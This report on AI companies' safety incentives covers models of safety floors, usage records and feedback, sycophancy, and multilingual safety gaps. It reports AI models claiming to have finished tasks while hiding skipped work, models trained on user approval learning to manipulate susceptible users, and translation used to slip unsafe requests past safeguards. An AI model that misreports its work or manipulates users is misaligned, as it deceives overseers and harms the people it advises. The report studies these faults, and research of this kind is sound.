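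A floor on the specialist backfires here if it lies between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75, the provider would lose more revenue than it saved. At 1.0 or above, the floor cannot reduce safety, but the provider leaves the specialist with no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this form, some floor just below the unregulated level backfires whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. The range is narrower when the provider's share is small. If the provider received 20% of the revenue, only floors between 0.9 and 1.0 would backfire.

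These figures assume a fixed split, but in the paper the companies bargain over it once they know the floor. In the paper's example, *r* is 1, unregulated safety is 0.5 and the floor is 0.49. The companies choose the split that gives them the highest combined profit, which raises the provider's share from 50% to about 88%. With this split, final safety still falls to 0.49, but the provider's own level drops only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.245. In simulations, a floor could also backfire under other standard bargaining rules.

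### One floor for many uses

A regulator that sets one safety floor for many uses will accidentally set it just below what some products already achieve, though it would have little reason to choose such a floor deliberately. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with one provider and three specialists, in a version of the game where buyers also pay for performance. A floor on the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three fields and in total. A floor on the provider alone raised safety slightly in every field. Floors on both kept that gain and improved the least safe product.

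New uses raise a further problem. Consider three separate pairs of companies that differ only in how much buyers pay for safety, and a floor of 0.9 on each specialist:

| Revenue per unit of safety (*r*) | Safety without a floor | Safety with a floor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | No product |

In the last row, the two companies cannot reach 0.9 without losing money. Shutting down the use is right if its harm exceeds its benefits, but not if the companies would lose money only because buyers fail to notice how safe it is. The specialist could comply without a loss if the provider had already brought the model to 0.6 for other customers. If a floor on specialists leads the provider to cut that general safety work, the firms with the least revenue leave first.

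Floors on both companies can raise both companies' profits, as the last two rows of the earlier table show. Without rules, each company pays the whole cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue it creates, so each does too little. Both would gain if they each did more, but the specialist could break a promise to do so after the provider had done its part. A legal requirement makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation. Their model does not cover another possible motive, raising the costs of smaller rivals.

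The gain depends on buyers paying for safety. In the game, more safety always brings in more revenue, and nobody outside the market suffers harm. Where buyers cannot recognise safety, requiring a minimum level of safety from both companies may still be worthwhile because of the harm it prevents, but it would reduce profits, so companies would have reason to oppose it.

### A provider and competing firms

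Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, replaces the single specialist with several firms that compete for customers. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much data to use for safety training.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider.
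3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to sell.

Accidents raise a firm's costs, and safety data makes them less frequent. The firm's cost per unit sold, apart from the fee, is

*a + b / (k + n<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>z</sup>*,

where *n* is the provider's data and *k* is the firm's own. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's data transfers to the firm's task, and *z* describes how quickly accidents decline as data increases. The constant *b* is the part of the cost that more data can reduce, and *a* is the rest.

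A firm adds data until one more example costs as much as it saves. This gives the firm a target for the total, *k + n<sup>ρ</sup>*, of

*(zbA / λ)<sup>1/(1+z)</sup>*,

where *λ* is the price of one example and *A* is the profit the firm loses for each unit by which its costs rise. If the provider has supplied less than the target, the firm makes up the difference. If the provider has supplied more, the firm adds nothing.

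An example with invented figures shows why the provider may invest too little. Suppose there are 16 firms, *z* is 1, *ρ* is 0.5, *b × A* is 100 and each example costs $1. Each firm's target is then 10. To every firm, the provider's examples count as the square root of their number, so 64 examples count as 8. The provider has already paid for its data by the time it negotiates with the firms, and they will pay only part of what the data is worth to them, assumed here to be half.

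| | Provider's choice | Best for all the companies together |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's data | 16 examples | 64 examples |
| Value to each firm | 4 | 8 |
| Data that each firm adds | 6 | 2 |
| Final level | 10 | 10 |
| Total spending on data | $112 | $96 |

The provider stops at 16 examples because it pays for all of them and receives half of the benefit. As a group, the firms would pay for more, but each negotiates separately. The provider's under-investment wastes $16 on duplicated work, but the product is equally safe in both columns because the firms make up the difference.

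This conclusion depends on firms being able to do safety work themselves. In Tsoy's model, firms can buy as much safety data as they want at a constant price, but many of the developers who spoke to Gao and colleagues had neither the staff nor the money. If firms add nothing, the product's safety depends entirely on the provider, which can leave it less safe if it recovers too little of the benefit.

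### How competition affects safety work

Competition encourages downstream firms to do more safety work than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry they are mostly offset by the rivals' losses. If the 16 firms' products are halfway between unrelated and identical, a cost reduction is worth six times as much to the firm that achieves it as to the industry as a whole.

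But the industry's profit is a poor standard for safety. Tsoy's main results also use "market welfare", which adds buyers' gains from trade but omits harm that the firms do not pay for. An appendix accounts for that harm. The table applies these standards to the 16 firms. Its last row assumes that the firms pay for a tenth of the harm and that enough data would eliminate the harm.

| What the calculation counts | Best level of safety data |
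|---|---|
| Combined profit of all the companies | 4 |
| Combined profit and buyers' gains from trade | 9 |
| Each firm's own profit (the market outcome) | 10 |
| Profit, buyers' gains and all harm | 28 |

Rivalry raises the firms' investment in safety from 4 to 10, which is too much by the first two standards but far too little when all the harm is counted. Tsoy's finding about competition is therefore compatible with serious under-investment. More competition does not reliably help either, because it also reduces profits and the sales that make safety work worthwhile.

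The result also assumes that a firm keeps the benefit of its own safety data. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes instead that one firm's checking produces precedents, tools and knowledge that help everyone who uses AI. Each firm then has reason to wait for others to pay for checking, and if firms bear almost none of the harm, checking almost disappears. Tsoy's assumption is a better fit for private training examples, but not for a discovery that children can get a toy to talk about matches, because every toymaker can learn from that once it becomes public.

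### Why minimum standards do not backfire in Tsoy's model

In the example, a floor of 9 on the downstream firms changes nothing, because each firm would reach 10 anyway. If the provider supplied less, the firms would add more. A floor of 12 makes each firm add two more units. The provider still supplies 16 examples, because the firms would have to supply any withheld data at their own expense. The model would then be worth less to them, and they would agree to a lower fee. In general, a floor on the firms never reduces the provider's contribution and sometimes increases it.

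A floor on the provider cannot reduce final safety either. When the provider supplies better data, the firms add less of their own, but they never go below their target. If the floor is very strict, however, firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to their simple cost curves and to how they treat competition and bargaining. In the worked example, the payment rule alone is enough to explain the disagreement. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the provider and the firm agree on shares of revenue before either does any safety work. If the provider later does less, the firm's costs rise but the provider's share stays the same. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates after doing its safety work, and its fee depends on what remains after the firm has paid for its own safety work.

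In a variant that uses the equations of Laufer and colleagues, with *r* at 2 and both cost constants at 1, the provider negotiates a fixed fee after its safety work, equal to half of the specialist's gain from the deal. The specialist now keeps all the revenue from its own improvements, so it adds 1.0 to safety instead of 0.5. The provider still adds 0.5, and final safety is 1.5. If the specialist must meet a floor of 1.4, the provider would earn 0.42 by doing no safety work and 0.75 by adding 0.5, so it still adds 0.5. No floor below 1.5 backfires, even though the cost curves are unchanged and the specialist has no competitors.

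In practice, much depends on whether a provider earns less when it leaves more safety work to the firms that use its model. A bank negotiating a large contract can demand a discount for a model that needs extra safety work, but a toymaker paying the list price cannot, which puts it closer to the specialist with a fixed split. This makes backfiring more plausible for small firms, but only where the provider was already doing some safety work for them. Neither paper tests its predictions against the behaviour of real companies.

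Bargaining also determines whether it matters who pays for accidents. In an extension of Tsoy's model where the provider and the firm also negotiate how much safety work the firm will do, moving part of an existing liability from the firms to the provider only raises the fee, to compensate the provider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the more usual view in the economics of accident law, that the choice does matter and liability should fall on whichever company can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. That is the safer assumption for firms that accept standard terms, because they cannot negotiate to correct a poor allocation.

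### A small use beside a large one

Tsoy's main model cannot by itself represent a company that neglects a small new use in favour of established customers. Its firms are identical, compete in one market and need the same kind of safety. It also excludes catastrophic harm and deals only with errors that become steadily rarer as training data increases. An extension would need several additions:

- Firms would have to differ in size and in how much harm they pay for.
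- Uses would need different kinds of safety work, and general work would have to transfer better to some than to others.
- Work on a new kind of harm would need a starting cost.
- Welfare would have to include harm to users and third parties. For catastrophes, the model would also need a limit on what a firm can pay, since a bankrupt firm leaves the rest of the harm to others.

Tsoy's appendices contain some of the parts needed for such a model, including firms with different costs, several kinds of safety and harm to consumers. Combining these suggests how a provider would divide its effort between uses. Suppose an established use and a new one need different safety data, the downstream firms add none, and accidents cost firms in the established use 100 times as much in total as firms in the new one. With *ρ* at 0.5 and *z* at 1, the provider collects about 22 times as much data for the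 established use. If the two uses start out equally risky, an interaction in the new use is then between four and five times as likely to go wrong as one in the established use.

Some gap in effort between the established use and the new one is justified, because effort does more good where more people benefit. But the gap is wider than it should be when firms bear a smaller share of the harm in the new use. If they bear 60% of the harm in the established use and 10% in the new one, counting all the harm would multiply the best amount of data by 1.4 in the established use and by 4.6 in the new one, before any adjustment for fees or competition.

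The starting cost makes the new use's position worse. If a provider recovers half of what its work is worth to a firm, and the firm pays for a tenth of the harm, the provider acts as if it bore only a twentieth of the harm. In the earlier example, where $5 million of work prevents $10 million of harm, the work is then worth only $0.5 million to the provider. But one piece of work can serve several uses, such as toys, homework helpers and games, which all need a model that behaves well with children. If the same $5 million protected more than ten uses of this size, the provider would profit from the work even though none of the firms could justify it alone.

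## What usage records and user feedback tell a company

To plan safety work that serves several small uses, a provider must know that those uses exist and how often they go wrong. It can look for this information in usage records (the conversations stored on its servers) and in feedback such as ratings, complaints and return visits. Usage records can reveal a use that nobody planned, but only if someone searches for it. Ratings are a weaker guide to safety, because people often approve of answers that harm them or someone else.

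### Personal advice in the usage records

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million consumer conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. An automated tool removed personal details, and a language model then sorted the messages into 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read the messages. In the table, the first three figures are for mid-2025 and the others are averages over about a year.

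| Use | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% |
| Writing and editing | 24% |
| Seeking information | 24% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Games and role play | 0.4% |

Personal topics made up a small share of the sample, but consumers sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If the average share held, about 50 million of those daily messages were about relationships and personal reflection. The earliest messages in the sample date from 17 months before OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. This does not prove neglect, since OpenAI may not have classified the messages until 2025, but it could have examined them earlier.

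A small use can also grow quickly. Messages involving images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7% of the total within a year, helped by new image tools in April 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the share at 7.8% and the number of ChatGPT users at more than a billion. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information are still the leading uses.

Personal advice makes up a larger share of use in Anthropic's records. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health accounted for 27% of these requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Chatterji and colleagues would have classified many of them as practical guidance. Relationship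 advice alone comes to about 0.7% of the Claude conversations, less than ChatGPT's 1.9%. Whether personal advice counts as a small use therefore depends heavily on how a company defines it.

Anthropic also checked these conversations for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. An automated grader found it in 9% of all guidance conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic focused its new training on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations, about a third of the total. That is a reasonable way to reduce the total, but it meant that the training did not target spirituality, the topic with the highest rate.

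The choice may have done little harm in this case. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance, and it improved on the other topics too. Many things change between models, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

Topics also differ widely in risk. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*, meaning a risk that the conversation would leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those showed a moderate or severe risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle did. A company that studied only its most common use would see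 little sign of the problem.

### What the published studies leave out

The sample that Chatterji and colleagues used excludes several groups, partly to protect privacy. Some of them matter a great deal for safety.

| Excluded from the sample | What is therefore missing |
|---|---|
| People who give their age as under 18 | Most conversations with children and teenagers |
| Deleted conversations | Chats that people regretted or wanted to hide |
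| People who opted out of training | Users who are most concerned about privacy |
| People who did not log in | Casual or anonymous use |
| Closed and banned accounts | Serious misuse, and people who left for good |
| Business and education plans | Much of the use at work and in schools |

OpenAI has more data than it publishes and may study some groups of users separately. But an outsider who relies on the published shares could badly misjudge how much people use chatbots for companionship in particular. Gizmodo contrasted OpenAI's study with a finding by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, that about one in three teenagers use chatbots for social interaction and relationships. Both findings can be right, because the study measures shares of messages sent by adults, while the survey measures the share of teenagers who use chatbots this way, however few messages they send.

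Other sources err in the opposite direction and overstate emotional uses. A 2025 analysis of posts on sites such as Reddit ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues consider that sample unrepresentative, and people probably post more often about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that corrected a letter.

Providers publish even less about the products that downstream firms build. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) pointed out that Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations without exposing them to its staff, covered only users of Anthropic's own app. They also found little or no published research on how widely or how well downstream firms install safeguards. A companion app or a talking toy could therefore have many users without appearing in any of these studies.

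OpenAI's newest figures, *Signals individual data*, have similar limits. Updated in October 2026, they cover messages up to September of that year but omit business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and countries with too little data, some of which may have languages that few other users speak. Large business customers lose little from such omissions because they can complain to an account manager, but someone who uses a small firm's companion app has no such contact at the provider.

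Categories chosen in advance also hide some uses. Chatterji and colleagues put health, fitness, beauty and self-care in a single category, so a question about stopping a psychiatric drug would probably be grouped with requests for workout plans. A request for help with a message to an abusive partner might count as personal writing, so the 1.9% would include neither this request nor the drug question.

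A company can reduce this problem by using software to group similar conversations without a fixed list of topics. Sharma and colleagues combined both methods by defining a category for people who treat Claude as an authority over them, then grouping descriptions of the conversations in it. One sizeable group consisted of people who did the reverse and required Claude to call them "Master". The researchers were not looking for this behaviour, and would have missed it if they had only counted the conversations in the category.

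### Rare conversations and large numbers

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of psychosis, mania, emotional attachment and suicidal planning among its users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted these shares of users into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
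|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so their numbers cannot be added. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes indirect signs and suicidal thoughts. At June 2025 volume, 0.05% of messages would be about 1.3 million a day.

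False alarms make these estimates uncertain. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, the error would add 800,000 people to the count. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people in crisis.

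For safety, the number of users at risk and how often the model fails them matter more than their share of all users. If ChatGPT mishandled 5% of cases among the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, 60,000 people a week would be affected. A company that served only those 1.2 million people would focus its testing on such cases, but a general-purpose provider can overlook them when it averages results across all users.

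### How feedback reaches training and release decisions

Ratings enter training mainly through a *preference model*, which learns from people's choices between answers to predict which they would prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also use synthetic examples based on written descriptions of good behaviour, but human feedback is still central. This feedback often comes from paid raters, but it can also come from the public. OpenAI used public ratings as an additional training signal in the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flattering.

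Ratings and return visits influence releases, because good A/B test results give the product team a strong case for launching a new version. Complaints take longer to have an effect, because someone has to read them, recognise a pattern and write a test. Anthropic's feedback buttons help, since each press shares the conversation with the company. Anthropic collected shared conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, gave part of each to its new models, and checked whether the new models continued the sycophancy.

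A company can also estimate satisfaction without asking for a rating. Chatterji and colleagues used a model to judge from a user's next message whether the user was satisfied with the previous answer. Conversations in which people expressed themselves, including chat, personal reflection and role play, did best, with more than seven good reactions for every bad one. The ratio was only 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. A manager who assigned engineers according to these figures would put them on technical help and media, and would regard emotional conversations as a success. This could make the product more useful but leave safety problems in emotional conversations unaddressed.

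### A decline that the average hides

Suppose an AI company tests an update and finds that users like it more in most conversations but much less in one uncommon use.

| | Share of chats | Approval before | Approval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uses | 98% | 70% | 73% |
| A new use | 2% | 70% | 40% |
| All chats | 100% | 70% | 72.3% |

The overall figure is *(0.98 × 73) + (0.02 × 40) = 72.3*, so the update appears to be an improvement. Even if approval in the new use had fallen to zero, the average would still have risen to 71.5%. A 30-point fall outweighs a 3-point gain elsewhere only if the affected use makes up more than 9% of chats, which is far more than any of the personal topics in OpenAI's usage study.

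A company can look for problems in a new use by reporting approval separately for each use, but it needs enough ratings to do so. Suppose it tries each version in 100,000 chats and users rate one chat in 100. A new use that makes up 2% of chats then gets only 20 ratings per version, barely enough to distinguish a 30-point fall in approval from chance. With a million chats per version, it gets 200 ratings, and a fall of that size is unmistakable. But a use that makes up 0.05% of chats would still get only five, so a company has to test the model directly for very rare uses.

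Average user ratings can also miss improvements. OpenAI compared answers with and without "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between the two. From ratings alone, the product team had no reason to add or reject the feature, although it might matter greatly to someone in danger. The result also shows that protecting a small group does not have to annoy everyone else.

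### When users like the harmful answer

If the update instead pleases people in the new use while harming them, their approval might rise from 70% to 85%. With the other figures unchanged, the overall average would be 73.2%. Separate figures for each use would no longer reveal the harm, because the update would seem to have worked best in the use where it harms people.

Experiments provide good evidence that this can happen. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged the person seeking advice to be in the wrong. They read an AI answer that either endorsed this person's behaviour or did not. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot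 over eight rounds. Half used a version that endorsed users' behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and half used a less agreeable one.

| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to return to it. A company that ran this comparison as an A/B test would have launched the version that left people less willing to apologise. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who cannot rate the chatbot.

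The experiments measured intentions immediately after a single session, and some participants may have changed their minds later. However, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an extended version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility.

Ratings from everyday use fit the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. In every topic area, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. These records alone cannot show that users liked the answers because of the risky behaviour, since nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Cheng and colleagues addressed this problem for one kind of advice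 by randomly assigning people to the two versions.

Training a model on user ratings can teach it to manipulate users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that used reinforcement learning to train models on approval from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the rest properly. Extra safety training and automated filtering helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler.

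Commercial training does not optimise for user approval alone, so the experiment shows what approval can teach a model rather than what it usually teaches. Sharma and colleagues also tested a method closer to actual practice. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and selected among them using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. This selection did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

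This result is better than raw approval would suggest, and it is evidence against the view that training on human preferences must make a chatbot more sycophantic. But the preference model did not correct sycophancy either. The test could have missed a modest effect, because the conversations were artificial and the automated grader sometimes gave different verdicts on answers that seemed alike.

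### Work that users cannot easily check

Users may also approve of bad work because they cannot tell it is bad. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large or vaguely specified tasks, the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down what they had left out. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper and run further tests, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report.

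Greenblatt found these faults mainly in work that a computer program cannot easily check, and suspects that training caused them. If a grader cannot tell whether a difficult part of a task is complete, a model can score better by skipping it and writing a confident summary than by trying it and visibly failing. Having a second model review the work only partly solved the problem. When a model cheated, it accomplished less but its work looked better, and reviewers often missed the cheating unless Greenblatt told them what kind to look for.

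This helps explain why established uses may receive better protection even when a company intends to treat all uses alike. Programmers' complaints are specific enough for the company to use in training, while a person who asks for a legal strategy or a research plan may not discover a fault for months, if ever. Greenblatt also found the models less trustworthy than Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect. He attributes this partly to his own unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic relying too much on its own metrics and its staff's experience with the models.

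The account is one expert's experience, supported by conversations with others, and it concerns models that Anthropic has since replaced. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. But he thought similar faults would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree, and he doubted that commercial pressure alone would remove the faults that are hardest to measure.

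When he asked a model directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. As an inexpensive check, a company could put the same question to its models after a sample of tasks and compare the answers with their original reports. This would catch omissions that the model can identify, but not errors it fails to detect.

### Problems that feedback does reveal

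Feedback can still reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. The most useful information is what people say and what happens to them later, rather than whether they liked an answer.

Usage records sometimes show that users regret relying on an AI. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to say that it had not sounded like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. These conversations received far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. Most people with such regrets probably never return to complain, but a company could hear from more of them by asking for a second rating later.

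Regret is a poor guide, though, when users have adopted false beliefs. Those who had also shown signs of acting on such beliefs gave above-average ratings. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held those beliefs. People regret a bad message because they see how the recipient reacts, but a person with a delusion may take every reaction as further proof. For this kind of harm, the company needs an assessor other than the user to judge the conversation, such as a clinician or a carefully checked automated grader.

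Conversation records can also reveal patterns that a count of thumbs-up ratings would miss. Anthropic found that Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when people pushed back against its answers, which they did most often when discussing relationships. It then built training scenarios from the different ways people pushed back. Some users also told Claude they had come to it because they could not find or afford a professional. Anthropic responded by planning separate tests of high-stakes advice on law, parenting, health and finance.

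Return visits are harder to interpret, because someone may come back every day either because the product is useful or because they no longer feel able to decide anything without it. Sharma and colleagues describe people who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first and became distressed about message limits. These people would look like loyal customers in a chart of daily use. Platformer argues that OpenAI faces a conflict because it wants distressed users to depend on ChatGPT less while it encourages everyone else to use it in more parts of their lives.

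A company that wants to know whether its advice helped people eventually has to ask them. Anthropic proposes interviewing people some time after they receive guidance, because a transcript does not show whether they followed it or what they would have done otherwise. People who were badly harmed may be the least likely to reply, so the company would also need reports from families, clinicians and others who see the consequences.

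## Tests that compare safety across uses and users

A company's staff or outside researchers can look for safety problems before users or their families report harm. They can give one system the same task in several settings, or give several systems the same task, and compare the results.

A safety gap found by such a test may have any of three causes. The company may have done less safety work for the weaker setting. The model may be less capable there in general, for example because it handles the language poorly. Or the task itself may be harder, as when a teenager hints at danger over an hour instead of stating it in one sentence. The cause affects the cost of closing the gap. Adding safety examples in a language the model already handles well costs much less than training it to handle the language.

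### Sycophancy in 38 languages

Developers do most of their safety training in English, and its effects can disappear in other languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into *low-resource* languages, which have little training text. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), translation raised the share of requests that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

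*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied users who want the model to agree with them, rather than deliberate attackers. It tested six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages, with 150 prompts on each of 33 topics. In one prompt, the user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks the model to agree that taxation is theft.

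The model does not write a reply. The researchers supply two, one that agrees and one that calls the plan tax fraud, and calculate how probable the model finds each of them:

*S(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)*

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is a reply of *N* tokens (words or fragments of words). Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the next token. Dividing by *N* keeps a reply from scoring lower merely because it is longer. If the agreeing reply scores higher by any margin, the model counts as sycophantic on that prompt. This forced choice avoids the problem that, when a model writes a language badly, a reader may be unable to tell agreement from nonsense.

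| Model | Well-resourced languages | Low-resource languages | Languages almost absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model was more sycophantic in the languages almost absent from training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in well-resourced ones. The difference ranged from 11.1 to 36.4 percentage points.

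The measure does not separate safety from understanding, though Shah and colleagues regard it as separating safety from fluency. A model that could not read Khmer might prefer the agreeing reply about half the time by chance, and the rates in the last column range from 35% to 57%. Chance alone does not explain why several models exceeded 70% on the most dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But in some of the published examples, the agreeing reply repeats more of the user's words, and a model can easily predict repeated words without understanding them.

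The results by topic also suggest that poor understanding plays a large part. If missing safety training were the main cause, the gap should be widest on the topics that safety training covers. Qwen's gap was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activity and drug use, and 18.2 points on neutral ones such as entertainment. The other models showed a similar pattern, although Sarvam-M's gap was six points wider on the dangerous topics.

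Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M had almost no gap for low-resource languages. Their developers designed them for particular language families, and at least ten of the 14 low-resource languages tested are widely spoken in India, which Sarvam-M targets. They are also the two largest of the six models, but size cannot fully explain this, because Sarvam-M had the widest gap of any model in languages almost absent from training.

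A gap between Hindi and Spanish is therefore not inevitable. However, the developers of these two models improved the models' general knowledge of the languages as well as their safety training. They also adapted the *tokenizer*, the component that splits text into tokens. An unsuitable tokenizer breaks words into many fragments, and the general-purpose models were more sycophantic in languages where this happened. Shah and colleagues treat the fragmentation as a cause, but those languages also have little training text, and their data cannot separate the effects of fragmentation and scarce text.

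### Missing safety training or missing knowledge

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the cause inside models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded a model's internal activity while it read harmful and harmless prompts in English. The difference between the two averages, *r<sub>en</sub>*, is a direction associated with refusing. They calculated the same difference for another language, *r<sub>ℓ</sub>*, and then the share of the English signal that remained:

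*(r<sub>en</sub> · r<sub>ℓ</sub>) / (r<sub>en</sub> · r<sub>en</sub>) × 100%*.

A figure of 100% would mean that a harmful prompt in a given language pushes the model towards refusal as strongly as one in English. For Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, the figure was below 10% in every model, and often negative, except for Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%.

The researchers also compared literal translations with versions that native speakers had rewritten using local expressions. Both versions usually kept very little of the signal, whereas the literal ones should have kept much more if unfamiliar cultural references were the main obstacle. This is evidence against the idea that the prompts were simply harder. It does not settle whether the models lacked safety training or language skills, because a model that fails to understand a request in Hausa is unlikely to recognize it as harmful.

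Written answers are better evidence on this point, since a model that gives a useful answer to a dangerous request must have understood it. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The analysis left out requests concerning copyrighted text because these turned out to measure ability, since a model that cannot reproduce a text will seem safe even if it does not refuse.

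On the other 75 requests, Llama gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) in the other languages. With only 75 requests, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An automated judge labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. If the labels are roughly right, Llama was capable enough in these languages to comply with some dangerous requests, and more safety training could have helped.

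### The cost of better protection in other languages

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, gives some idea of how much data that training would require. It describes a safety filter that was trained on only 1,000 examples and outperformed larger filters. In Hindi, 40,000 carefully selected training examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unselected ones. These amounts are small for a large AI company, so cost is a weak excuse for skipping the training in languages its models already know fairly well.

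But Lemofouet and colleagues also conclude that such methods achieve little when the model's pretraining data contained hardly any of the language. The company would first have to pay to improve the model's general ability in that language, and would presumably do so only if it expected enough customers. The safety gap would then result from a decision about the market, and a safety team could not close it alone.

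Translated tests can also miss some risks. The review cites an open OpenAI model that, in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. A translated list of English prompts is unlikely to cover this danger. African languages have fewer safety tests than other regions' languages, although the review may understate existing work because it covers only studies written in English. Downstream firms that adapt a safe model to a new language can also weaken its safeguards, even if all the new training data is harmless.

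Developers of safety filters now report covering many languages, in one case 119. However, much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated from English, so the number of languages is a poor guide to how well the filters recognise local dangers.

### Newer commercial models

The results above come mostly from small open models. Shah and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that many speakers of low-resource languages have poor internet connections and need models that run on their own devices. However, the results do not establish how well the leading commercial systems protect these speakers.

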